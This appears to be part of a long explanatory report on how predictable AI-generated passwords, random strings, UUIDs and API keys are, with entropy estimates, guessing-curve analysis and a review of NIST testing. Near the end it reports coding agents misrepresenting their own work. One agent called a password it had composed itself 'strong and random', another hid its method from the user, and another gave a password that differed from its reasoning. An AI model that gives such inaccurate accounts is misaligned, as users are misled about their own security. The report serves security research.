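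About 84% of random 16-character passwords contain a repeated character. Among 50 such passwords, about eight should have no repeats, but all 50 that Claude wrote had none. For a random 20-character password, closer to the length GPT-5.2 usually produced, the chance of no repeats is about 5%.

Irregular suggests that Claude avoids repeats because a string with repeats looks less random. This fits the evening-out described in the last section, since a model writing the tenth character of a password has the first nine in its context.

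In *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, a post on his blog, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the finding "not surprising" and thought it would matter more once AI agents create accounts by themselves. One of his readers objected that a string without repeats can be perfectly random, because a generator can shuffle the characters like a pack of cards and deal from the top. The reader is right about the strength of such a password, since ruling out repeats removes less than 3 of the 98 bits of entropy in a random 16-character password. But another reader replied that password generators draw each character separately, so repeats do turn up in their output.

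The missing repeats therefore help identify a password's source but weaken the password very little. A single password without repeats doesn't show that a model wrote it, since 16% of random passwords have none either. Five from the same place would be suspicious, because five random passwords would all lack repeats only about once in 11,000 cases.

Another visible habit also removes fairly little randomness. GitGuardian found that nearly all the models cycle through a capital letter, a digit, a symbol and a small letter, with slight variations. If a 16-character password followed that cycle exactly but was otherwise random, it would still have about 63 bits of entropy, far too many for most attackers to crack. These passwords are weak because the models fill the pattern with the same few characters in much the same order.

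GitGuardian also tested whether these habits are consistent enough to identify which model wrote a previously unseen password. It used the first sample to build a profile of each selected model with a Markov chain, a table of how often each character follows another. Using these profiles on a second set of model-written passwords, it identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. Many of the errors were mix-ups between similar models. The method is crude, but a random guess among 11 providers would be right only about 9% of the time.

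Others have found similar fingerprints in other kinds of output. *One Sequence Is Enough* (November 2026) describes a way to identify a model from a single answer containing a sequence of whole numbers. In *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025), models built passwords from people's profile data, and each model had its own patterns. Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon, three older open models, wrote more weak passwords than the others, which the paper attributes to repetitive output. That task differs from a request for a random password because an attacker can look up the personal data.

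### The favourites change with the request

The two 2026 studies disagree about details, even for the same model, and the gaps are too large to be chance. In Irregular's list for Claude Opus 4.6, 30 passwords start with an uppercase letter and 20 with a lowercase one, but GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus passwords always start with a lowercase letter. The six-character fragment that appears in 6% of GitGuardian's GPT-5.2 passwords starts 21 of Irregular's 50 (42%).

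The likely cause is that the two companies asked differently, but nobody can check because GitGuardian, unlike Irregular, did not publish its prompt and temperature. Irregular also found that wording made a large difference with Google's image model, Nano Banana Pro. When asked for a picture of a sticky note on a monitor with a secure password written on it, the model strongly favoured the example password from a well-known xkcd comic. When asked to choose a random password and write that on the note, it usually followed the ordinary Gemini pattern.

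As with single numbers, the victim is probably only a little safer if the attacker doesn't know the prompt's wording. Both studies found that Opus 4.6 produced a narrow range of passwords, and an attacker could try several common wordings. Some patterns also seem to hold across testers. GitGuardian found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's passwords always start with a capital letter, and a reader of Schneier's blog who informally asked the same model for 50 passwords reported that all 50 did.

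Users are unlikely to notice this, because each of them normally sees only one password and it looks fine. Gemini 3 Pro's output did include a warning against using the password it had generated, but the reason given was that the password had passed through servers. That is a real but separate risk, and the warning did not mention that the password was easy to predict.

### Which models these results cover

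Irregular published full lists for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GitGuardian tested 40 models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 mini and the GPT-5 family from OpenAI, Mistral Medium 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, and models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Google and xAI. The three models Kaspersky tested date from spring 2025 or earlier.

Newer models have replaced most of these. A later Anthropic risk assessment covers Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models as released by the end of September. Nobody appears to have published a password test on any model released since the middle of 2026.

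The particular favourites are therefore probably out of date. A string that Opus 4.6 gave 36% of the time may be a poor guess for Opus 5.5. But the evidence so far suggests that many newer models still have favourites. Opus 4.6 repeated itself more than much smaller, older and less capable models did. In the test by Ezaki and his colleagues described earlier, GPT-6 Sol still picked its "random" 1% of customer requests by a rule that an outsider could work out. That was a different task, though, and a developer could fix passwords specifically, for example by training the model to call a random generator whenever someone asks for a password.

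Passwords that older models generated remain predictable even if newer models generate better ones. Anyone still using a password that Opus 4.6 generated in early 2026 has one that follows the patterns Irregular published.

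## How many guesses would it take to find a model-written password?

Password strength meters give model-written passwords high ratings. Besides the KeePass rating of about 100 bits, Irregular reports that zxcvbn, a popular meter from Dropbox, estimated that one of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords would take centuries to crack. But an attacker who knew the model's most common password would guess about a third of its passwords on the first attempt.

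### What a strength meter measures

The simplest password meters multiply a password's length by the logarithm of the size of its character set, so 16 characters from a set of 70 score about 98 bits. Wheeler (2012), in *zxcvbn*, pointed out that this is only correct if the user picked the characters at random, which people rarely do. Wheeler's meter therefore looks for patterns such as dictionary words, names, keyboard runs, dates and repeated characters, gives them a low score, and treats the rest as random.

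A typical model-written password contains none of these patterns, so the meter treats nearly the whole string as random and gives an estimate close to that of the simple formula. The models' shared habits, such as mixing character types and avoiding repeats, only raise the score.

A better formula would not solve this. Bonneau explains in *The science of guessing* that entropy describes a whole distribution, not a single string, and that the right measure for one password is its surprise value, which depends on how likely the source was to produce it. For example, Clements prints sample passwords that each had about 56 bits when he generated them, and warns readers never to use them. Their characters are as varied as before, but anyone can now look them up. A meter could store the typical patterns of each language model, as zxcvbn stores common human passwords, but somebody would have to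 update it for every new model.

### Two estimates from Irregular

Irregular made two estimates of the real entropy, using different methods on different models.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Character counts in 50 passwords | Log-probabilities from one response |
| Password length | 16 characters | 20 characters |
| Entropy if random | 98 bits | Over 120 bits |
| Estimated entropy | 27 bits | 20 bits |
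| Entropy of the first character | 2.08 bits | 2.19 bits |

Irregular counted how often each character appeared at each position in Claude's passwords. One letter came first in 52% of them and another in 18%. With the rarer letters included, the first position had 2.08 bits of entropy. Adding up all the positions gave 27 bits.

Anthropic does not disclose its models' token probabilities, but OpenAI let Irregular see the five most likely candidates for each token of GPT-5.2's answer. The first character of the password was the least predictable. Most of the others had less than 1 bit of entropy, which makes them easier to guess than a coin flip, and the 15th character had a 99.7% chance of being the digit that appeared. The whole password had about 20 bits.

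Press reports often mixed these figures up. Gizmodo gave 2.08 bits as the entropy per character of model-written passwords, but that figure is for the first character of Claude's passwords. At that rate, a 16-character password would have 33 bits. SC Media's *AI-generated passwords pose security risks due to predictable patterns* reported 20 to 27 bits for model-written passwords and 98 to 120 for random ones, as if each range were the spread of a single measurement.

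The estimate is also lower for GPT-5.2, which hardly ever repeated a password, than for Claude, which repeated passwords constantly. At least one of the two estimates must be a poor guide to how easily an attacker could guess that model's passwords.

### Is 27 bits right for Claude?

The entropies of the individual positions add up to the entropy of the whole password only if the positions are independent. Otherwise the sum is an upper limit, because it counts the same uncertainty more than once. In Irregular's list, the third character has 1.10 bits of entropy on its own, but only 0.08 bits once the first character is known. Irregular's sum includes the full 1.10 bits and overcounts in the same way at later positions.

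The alternative is to treat each whole password as one outcome. One string appeared 18 times, three appeared twice and 26 appeared once, so the Shannon entropy in the sample is

0.36 × log₂(1/0.36) + 3 × 0.04 × log₂ 25 + 26 × 0.02 × log₂ 50 ≈ 0.53 + 0.56 + 2.93 ≈ 4.0 bits.

So the same 50 passwords give 27 bits by one method and 4 bits by the other. Four is certainly too low. The second method treats every password outside the sample as impossible, so it can't give more than log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits for a sample of 50, even one from a perfect random generator. Bonneau had the same problem with almost 70 million Yahoo passwords. His estimate of Shannon entropy was still rising at the full sample size, and 42.5% of the sample were passwords that appeared only once.

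The 27-bit estimate is also hard to believe. The most common password made up 36% of the answers and contributes very little entropy, so the other 32 answers would need to average about 41 bits to bring the total up to 27. Three strings appeared twice among those 32. If the model had drawn evenly from 2^41 possibilities, the chance of even one repeat would be about one in four billion. A very uneven source could in principle average 41 bits and still repeat itself, so the repeats don't prove the estimate wrong, but the real figure is probably well below 27 bits.

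GitGuardian's larger sample supports this. Its 200 passwords from Opus 4.6 included 70 different strings, so the entropy within that sample is at most log₂ 70, or 6.1 bits. If all 200 had been different, it would have been 7.6 bits.

### Is 20 bits right for GPT-5.2?

The GPT-5.2 estimate uses a better method. Each token's probability already accounts for the characters before it, so the sum does not count any uncertainty twice. Averaged over many responses, the sum would approach the model's actual entropy.

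Irregular used only one response, and nobody has published how much the total varies from one response to the next. The response was also unusual because it began with a capital V, which starts only one of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords on Irregular's list. According to the log-probabilities, a lowercase v had a 46% chance of coming first, but 44 of the 50 listed passwords (88%) start with one. This gap is much too large to be chance, but a difference in temperature or in the sentence that introduced the password might explain it.

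A smaller error goes in the other direction. OpenAI disclosed only five candidates per token, so Irregular treated all the others as a single sixth candidate. For the first character, the others had a combined probability of 19%. If that was spread evenly over the remaining 65 characters, the entropy was about 3.3 bits instead of 2.2. The error must be much smaller at positions where one character had nearly all the probability.

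Repeated passwords provide a rough independent check. Irregular's list of 50 GPT-5.2 passwords contains 1,225 pairs, one of which matched. If GPT-5.2 chose evenly among the million or so possibilities that 20 bits suggests, only about one in 850 samples of that size would contain a match. The match therefore suggests that some GPT-5.2 passwords are far more likely than one in a million. But it is only one match, and GitGuardian found none in 200 passwords from the same model. The match may have been chance, or the two companies' prompts may have produced different amounts of variety.

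### From bits to guesses

Irregular translates 20 bits into about a million guesses. That would be right if there were a million equally likely passwords and the attacker had a list of them. When some passwords are more likely than others, Bonneau shows that Shannon entropy has no direct connection with the difficulty of guessing. James Massey proved that the average number of guesses is at least about a quarter of 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy in bits, or some 260,000 guesses for 20 bits. But an attacker willing to settle for breaking only some accounts can do far better than the average, and there is no limit to how much better.

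A few very strong passwords can also distort the average, as in the earlier example of Claude's favourite. In 2009 attackers stole 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. Bonneau calculates that the twenty-odd users who seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings raise the average guess number for the whole site above 2^106.

For this reason Bonneau recommends a guessing curve, which plots the number of guesses per account against the share of accounts they open. The curve assumes the best possible list of guesses, so it measures the strength of the passwords, not the quality of the cracking software. The table gives three points on the curve for Yahoo users. Its last column gives the strength of a random password that would take the attacker the same effort to guess, calculated as log₂(guesses ÷ share of accounts).

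| Share of accounts opened | Guesses per account | Equivalent random password |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 55,000 | 17.7 bits |
| 50% | About 2.1 million | 22.0 bits |
| 75% | About 106 million | 27.1 bits |

Bonneau had to use a statistical model for the rarer passwords, so the lower rows are less certain.

The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 starts much higher. The most popular password at Yahoo belonged to 1.08% of users, while Claude's most common password made up 36% of its answers, about 33 times as much. The start is also the best-measured part of the curve. With 50 samples, the standard error on the 36% is about 7 percentage points, so the 1.5 bits of min-entropy calculated earlier could be off by about 0.3.

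The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, can extend the curve slightly. It estimates the chance that the next result will be new as the share of the sample made up of results that appeared only once. For Claude that is 26 out of 50, or 52%, so the 30 strings already on the list should cover about 48% of future answers to the same request. Irregular's data support this, since four of the ten further passwords it collected from Opus 4.6, at the highest temperature Anthropic allows, were already on the list.

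An attacker would find roughly half of the passwords that Opus 4.6 wrote for this request within 30 guesses, but would need about two million guesses to find half of the passwords that Yahoo users made up. The published data are not enough for a reliable estimate for the other half of the Opus passwords. Some of those may take a few hundred guesses and others many billions.

This comparison assumes that the attacker knows the password came from Opus 4.6 and roughly how the user asked for it. Bonneau found that such knowledge helps little with passwords people choose, since switching from a general list to one made for a particular group of users never more than doubled an attacker's efficiency. It matters much more for models, whose favourites differ. No password appears on more than one of Irregular's three lists. But an attacker with a list for each of GitGuardian's 40 models could alternate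 between them and need at most 40 times as many guesses. That adds at most 5.3 bits, less than one extra random character would.

### How guessers order their candidates

A guessing curve assumes a perfectly ordered list of guesses, which real attackers can only approximate. Researchers have worked on this since 1979, when Robert Morris and Ken Thompson tested about 3,000 passwords against a dictionary and every six-character string, and recovered 84% of them. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, broke into computers partly by trying 350 words as passwords. Cracking programs in the 1990s added rules that turn one word into many variants, for example by capitalising it or replacing letters with digits.

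Later methods learn the probabilities from leaked passwords. *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation* (2019) dates the first of these, which used Markov chains, to 2005. A Markov chain gives a string's probability by multiplying character frequencies along it, so a program can rank strings it has never seen. Probabilistic grammars, which came next, split passwords into building blocks, such as a word followed by two digits, and learn how common each structure is and what usually fills it. Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, used neural networks to model how well passwords resist guessing.

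The most recent guessers are language models trained on leaked passwords. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took GPT-2, a small OpenAI model trained on web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. They compared it with PassGPT, a similar model trained only on passwords, and with Hashcat, a standard rule-based cracking program. The table shows the share of 2.4 million other RockYou passwords that each one found.

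| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | Not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

The rules are at least as good as the language model for the first 100,000 guesses, and the language model does better after that. These percentages are much lower than those on the Yahoo curve because Anand and colleagues removed every test password that also appeared in the training data and counted each remaining one once, so the popular passwords that open most accounts are missing.

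Language models need this extra training to guess passwords well. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested three small open models without it, and they struggled. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, describes PassLLM, a system that uses both training and some personal information about the target. It found the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 guesses, depending on the dataset.

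All of these results are for passwords that people chose. PassGPT+ handled passwords of up to 10 characters, while the model-written ones in Irregular's lists mostly have 14 or more. But trying likely candidates first does not depend on who wrote the password, and uneven password generators have been vulnerable to it before. In 1993 NIST adopted a scheme that built pronounceable passwords from random syllables. Ravi Ganesan and Chris Davies showed a year later that it produced some passwords more often than others. Clements explains that an attacker can then concentrate on the likelier ones. GitGuardian says an attacker could use Markov chains built from language models' passwords to guess new ones far more efficiently than by trying every combination, but it did not report how many guesses this would take.

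Researchers could estimate how many guesses a model-written password would take without running through the whole list. Stanek (2024), in *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, describes a method by Matteo Dell'Amico and Maurizio Filippone that estimates a password's place in a guesser's list. The guesser's model generates a random sample of n passwords, and each sampled password with probability p stands for 1/(n × p) passwords. For example, in a sample of 1,000, a password with a one-in-a-million probability stands for 1,000 passwords. Adding up these numbers for every sampled password more likely than the target gives the approximate number of guesses that come before it. Nobody seems to have published a curve showing what share of model-written passwords would be found after a given number of guesses. The closest thing is Kaspersky's strength test, which was not built for these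 passwords.

### Login pages and stolen files

A password that is safe on a login page can be easy to guess from a stolen file, because a website can limit login attempts. Bonneau found no agreed limit. Usability researchers recommended 10 attempts, a US government guideline recommended 3, and many websites had no limit. User-chosen passwords offer less than 10 bits of protection against 10 guesses per account, so those guesses open at least 1% of accounts.

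A limit of 3 or 10 attempts does not protect users who received Opus 4.6's most common password. It would probably protect most people with a GPT-5.2 password, since no string came up more than twice in 50 answers. A GPT-5.2 password may even be safer than one made from a pet's name and a birthday, because the personal information that PassLLM relies on would not help to guess it. Attempt limits usually apply per account, so an attacker can try one common password on many accounts. How well that works depends on how many of the accounts have model-written passwords, which GitGuardian thinks are still uncommon.

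In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen the website's password file. A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The attacker hashes one candidate after another and looks for a match, and the website can't stop the guessing because it isn't involved. Wheeler recommends adding a salt, a different random value mixed into each user's hash, so that the attacker can't test one computation against every account at once. He also recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which makes every guess take longer.

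Irregular says a million guesses take seconds, but this assumes a simple, fast hash and explicitly excludes slow hashing and attempt limits. The next table compares how long it takes to try every possibility with a fast hash, at a billion guesses a second, and a slow one, at a thousand. These speeds are round numbers for illustration.

| Strength | Fast hash | Slow hash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
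| 27 bits | 0.13 seconds | 37 hours |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 2.3 million years |
| 98 bits | 10 trillion years | 10 million trillion years |

Making each guess a million times slower adds the equivalent of 20 bits to every password. This greatly helps a 56-bit password, which Joseph Bonneau and Stuart Schechter considered adequate if the website also uses slow hashing. A 20-bit password is still too weak, because an attacker can wait 17 minutes or use more computers, and a password that comes first on the attacker's list gets practically no protection.

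### Has anyone used this in an attack?

No publicly documented breach appears to have relied on the predictability of model-written passwords. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Pose Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, covers warnings and experiments with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, but includes no named victim. Irregular says the attack could become practical if somebody built tools for it, and does not report cracking any real accounts.

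The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A successful guess looks like an ordinary login in a website's records, so investigators would have little reason to ask whether a language model had written the password. People who crack stolen password files rarely publish their methods. On the other hand, few accounts have model-written passwords so far, and attackers can still break into plenty of others using passwords that people chose themselves.

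## Are the keys, identifiers and random strings that models write any better?

The few published tests suggest that models are no better at writing plain random strings, identifiers and keys than they are at writing passwords. There is much less evidence than for passwords, though. Models might plausibly have done better, because they learn people's firm ideas about what a good password looks like from their training text, and there are fewer conventions to copy for random strings, identifiers and keys.

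### Random strings

The main evidence on plain strings comes from *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, where all six models failed a test of 16-character strings. Each model wrote 1,000 strings in five batches of 200. The table shows the results for each model, including the largest gap, in percentage points, between the actual and expected running totals.

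| Model | Characters used, out of 95 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 12.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 15.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 19.7 |

A perfectly random source would use all 95 characters and have a gap of about 2 points in samples of this size. MiniMax-M2.5 used every character but still had a larger gap than Claude Opus 4.6, which left out 27, so a model that uses every character doesn't necessarily use them evenly. The models typically overused #, @, the digits and some letters.

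Kimi-K2.5 is the most striking case. It never produced 66 of the characters, though an even source would have produced each of them about 168 times. But a small character set does not by itself make a string easy to guess. A 16-character string drawn evenly from 29 characters has about 78 bits of entropy, which is plenty.

This test pools all the characters, so it ignores their order, which probably matters more. In one example from the same paper, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a random string as a first step in drawing a number, and it repeatedly began with the same eight characters, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did with passwords. The first five of Qwen's eight are the letters and digits, in the same order, of an opening that Irregular found to be common in passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. So password habits seem to carry over to other strings, and to other companies' models.

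### Identifiers that must not repeat

Programs label database records, files and transactions with identifiers, which cause trouble if two things share one. A common choice is the universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit number that any computer can generate without a central register. *RFC 9562* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the internet standard for UUIDs, describes several versions. In version 4, a random or pseudorandom generator supplies 122 bits, and the other six are fixed to mark the version and layout.

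Nothing checks that a version 4 UUID is new, so its uniqueness depends entirely on probability. Suppose a program draws n identifiers evenly from N possibilities. They form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/N, so the chance that no two match is about e^(−n²/2N). Setting this to one half gives

n ≈ √(2 ln 2 × N) ≈ 1.2 × √N.

*CASTILLO* (2025), which describes a dataset of model responses, uses the same rule to check that its 64-bit labels are long enough.

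With 122 random bits, it takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ identifiers to reach a 50% chance of a duplicate. *A Comparative Analysis of Identifier Schemes* (2025) gives 1.9 × 10¹⁸ because its last step drops a factor of √2. Davis and his co-authors mention a rate of 10 million identifiers per second per machine. At that rate, one machine would take about 8,600 years to reach the 50% point.

If a model's UUIDs had only 20 bits of real unpredictability, the figure Irregular estimated for one GPT-5.2 password, the chance of a repeat would reach 50% after about 1,200 identifiers. This is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have estimated the entropy of model-written UUIDs. It also assumes that the model chooses evenly among about a million options, and a model that strongly favoured some of them would repeat itself much sooner. One that gave the same answer 36% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did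 with passwords, would more likely than not give that answer at least twice in five requests.

The evidence that such duplicates occur is anecdotal. In *LLMs and UUIDs*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, one developer describes a duplicate-key error, which a database gives when a new record's identifier is already in use. The developer traced it to a model repeating UUIDs it had already written. Another participant asked ChatGPT for six UUIDs and found that all were valid and none turned up in a Google search. The search is a weak check, because a model can repeat its own UUIDs even if they don't appear on the web.

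The same participant then asked for five UUIDs that were already in use. The first two that ChatGPT gave were well-known examples from documentation, one of them from the Wikipedia article on UUIDs. It could therefore reproduce at least two complete identifiers from memory, and a UUID's format doesn't show whether it is new or memorized.

No published study appears to have collected model-written UUIDs in bulk, as GitGuardian did for passwords. In the customer-request test by Ezaki and colleagues, ordinary generators produced the identifiers and the models only read them.

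### An API key with a pattern

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to prove that it may use a service. A predictable key can let an attacker in, whereas a duplicate identifier is usually just an accident. Irregular published a predictable key that a coding agent (a language model that writes files and runs commands on a computer) had put into the code of a small web service. The key's random-looking part has 24 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f), and Irregular pointed out that they alternate strictly between digits and letters.

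About one in 36 million random hexadecimal strings of that length would alternate like this, starting with a digit. Each of the ten digits also appears once before any repeats, and the letters run through all six possibilities, then all six again. This looks like the same tendency to use characters evenly that keeps repeated characters out of models' passwords.

A random string of 24 hexadecimal characters has 96 bits of entropy. One that alternates between letters and digits but is otherwise random has about 71, which is still enough to stop most attackers from guessing it. Whether the key was weak depends on how often the agent would write the same or a similar one again, and one example is not enough to tell. Irregular did not publish a repeated test for API keys, and nobody else seems to have done one for keys or session tokens.

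### What the standard test suites check

Engineers often check random data with the Statistical Test Suite from NIST, the software that goes with the manual cited at the start. It has 15 tests. Each takes a long sequence of 0s and 1s, looks for one type of departure from randomness and gives a p-value. Between them they cover the following:

- Balance. The frequency tests compare the numbers of 0s and 1s, over the whole sequence and within blocks.
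- Clumping. The runs tests check whether unbroken stretches of 0s or 1s are too long or too short.
- Repetition. Several tests count short patterns, and the spectral test looks for regular cycles.
- Hidden simplicity. The linear complexity test, for example, checks whether a short and simple circuit could have produced the sequence.

These tests use only the data, so a key can pass them all even if somebody else can reproduce it, like the encrypted counting numbers described at the start. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) calls the suite a measure of how bad a generator is, and warns that a bad generator may pass some of the tests.

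*Secure Password Generator Based on Secure Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (2025) used a different set of NIST tests to compare Java's built-in random number generator with three cryptographic ones. The Java generator lacks their protection against prediction, but it passed every test. On the test of whether successive outputs are independent, its median p-value was 0.401, compared with 0.391 to 0.398 for the cryptographic generators.

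The NIST suite is also of little use on a single key. Each test needs a sequence of a minimum length, and *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) explains that the results are unreliable below it. A 128-bit key is too short for most of the 15 tests, so a tester has to join many keys into one long sequence. When NIST announced in 2022 that it would revise the manual, it planned to address shorter sequences, among other technical points.

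The standard by Sönmez Turan and colleagues comes closer to measuring what matters, because it estimates min-entropy. It applies ten estimators to the data and takes the lowest result. The simplest converts the share of the most common output into bits, much as the earlier calculation did for Claude's most common password. Others measure how soon outputs repeat, how strongly each output depends on the one before, and how well a program can predict the next output from earlier ones.

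The standard also requires restart tests, in which the tester restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 outputs each time. A source may look varied over one long run and still begin the same way after every restart. Language models have a very similar problem, since every new conversation is in effect a restart.

But the estimators work only from the data, so a predictable source with a well-hidden pattern can still get a high estimate. Sönmez Turan and her co-authors therefore assume that the developer understands how the source produces its randomness, but nobody understands a language model's preferences that well. There also seem to be no published results from these estimators on model-written strings, although running them on a large enough collection would be fairly easy.

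### Running the tests on models

Researchers have run the NIST suite on model output at least twice. In *Evaluating the Quality of Randomness and Entropy in Tasks*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked several models for 10,000 whole numbers up to 255 and, separately, for random passwords. They tested the output with a tool that has nine tests. The table shows the share of results that were clear passes.

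| Source | Numbers | Passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Python's secure generator | 89% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 33% |
| Phi-3 (two runs for numbers) | 22% and 25% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | Not reported |

Python's 89% is what an ideal source should get, because the tool counts a result as a clear pass only if the p-value lies between 0.1 and 0.99. It treats values above 0.99 as failures because they suggest that the data are too regular. A participant in the Julia forum discussion got such data after asking for 100 random whole numbers from a range of 11. Each number came up 8, 9 or 10 times, and a random source would produce counts that even only about twice in a million attempts.

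The results for numbers are fairly convincing, at least for these older models, but the password results are much weaker evidence. All the percentages are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from one result per test, which would make the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini a single test. The researchers also found repeated passwords from Gemma 2 and Phi-3, but they had set the temperature to 0, where repeats are expected.

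The researchers also didn't compare these passwords with ones from a secure generator. Computers store each ordinary text character as a byte that starts with a 0 bit, so even random passwords can fail tests designed for random bits. If the researchers tested the passwords in that form, some of the failures come from the encoding, not the model.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 25 open models in 237 configurations, which varied the temperature, standing instructions and other settings. The researchers asked each configuration for random sequences built from two tokens, either 0 and 1 or an arbitrary pair such as "car" and "sun", which they converted to bits. On average, 74% of the sequences of 0s and 1s passed a given randomness test, compared with 46% for the other pairs. Because the answers were at most 500 tokens long, the absolute scores are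 unreliable, but the comparison between pairs should be sound.

The researchers also examined the models' log-probabilities to find the source of the bias. For most pairs, the two tokens' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, the next token was largely determined before sampling.

Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models do better with 0 and 1 because random-looking sequences of them are common in training text. If so, models may also be better at hexadecimal strings, which are common in code, than at passwords with symbols, but this has not been tested.

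Their main aim was to identify a model from its bad randomness. Given 32 answers from an unknown source, their method picked the right one of the 237 configurations 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random guess. The sequences of 0s and 1s, which did much better on the NIST tests, were almost as easy to trace as the other pairs (75.5% against 76.1%).

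## Where do model-written secrets turn up in real software?

A developer can end up with a model-written secret without asking for one. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to build a small web application that stores customer records. The application's database needs an administrator password before it will start, so the agent writes one into a configuration file, generating it token by token like the rest of the file. The database accepts any string, so the application runs. The agent reports that it is ready, and the developer may never open the file.

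It is also easier for the agent to make up a password, since using a secure random generator would take a separate command and a way of getting the result into the file. Irregular published examples of what agents wrote during ordinary setup tasks, including a random-looking password for a MariaDB database, a password for a PostgreSQL database made from familiar words, and a settings file for a Redis server with a comment telling the developer to replace the password before real use. That comment helps only if somebody reads it, and people can overlook details in what an agent writes. Irregular's own researchers did not notice at first that the coding agent that wrote the scripts for their password tests had set the temperature to 0.7.

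Models also make up passwords outside programming. When ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser that can act on web pages on its own, registered a new user on the forum Hacker News, it made up the password itself.

Kozak, Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, gave an open-source agent 93 software setup tasks, using five models from 2024 and 2025. The agent took at least one insecure step in 21% of runs. For every model, the most common insecure step was exposing sensitive information, for example by writing database credentials into a script. The true share of runs may be higher, because the automatic detector found only 11 of the 18 insecure steps in a hand-checked sample. Most of the steps it missed were borderline, however. Kozak and colleagues did not report whether the agents had made up the credentials or received them with the task.

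*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that models often hardcode credentials, or write them directly into the program, in code that connects to an SQL database. Hardcoded credentials made up 27.8% of the weaknesses in the Java samples and 7.2% of those in the Python samples.

### Composing a password or calling a generator

Irregular asked several coding agents for a password, including Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. All of them could have obtained a strong password with a single command. This is what they did:

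| Agent and model | Asked to "generate" a password | Asked to "suggest" a password |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Composed it in several runs | Not reported |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes used a secure generator, composed it in several runs | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Usually composed it, sometimes used a secure generator | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually used a secure generator | Composed it |
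| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | Usually used a secure generator | Composed it |

Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular does not explain why. "Suggest" may read more like a request for an idea, which a model would normally answer in text. Most people would not expect the two requests to differ, and the answer may not show whether the agent wrote the password itself.

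GPT-5.3-Codex, at its highest reasoning effort, composed a password itself and described it as strong and random. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reasoned that such a simple request needed no tools, but did not mention this in its answer. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex planned to generate the password locally without external tools and to check with the user first. It then asked only about the length and character types, so the user had no chance to object to the method. In another run, the password in its answer differed from the one in its reasoning.

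The wording of larger tasks also mattered. When asked to set up a "secure" MariaDB server, some agents often generated the password securely. They sometimes wrote the password themselves when asked just to set up a MariaDB server and then, in a second request, to configure its main administrator account. The second version is probably closer to how people work, because someone trying to get an application running has little reason to mention security.

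These tests are good evidence that agents compose passwords when they could easily generate them randomly, and that small changes in wording affect whether they do. The tests don't show how often this happens, because Irregular describes the results with words like "usually" and "sometimes" and doesn't give the number of attempts. It also tested Cursor and Antigravity but gives no separate results for them. The models date from early 2026 or before. Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor within a few months, so newer agents may well do better, although nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

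### Secrets that many generated applications share

Some of the secrets that models put into software don't look random. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), from the security company Invicti, describes 20,656 complete web applications that a researcher there generated with a range of models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researcher varied the theme, technology and temperature, and asked for applications ready for real use. Each model reused its own set of stock secrets across applications. One obvious English phrase, used by several models, appeared in 1,182 of the applications (5.7%).

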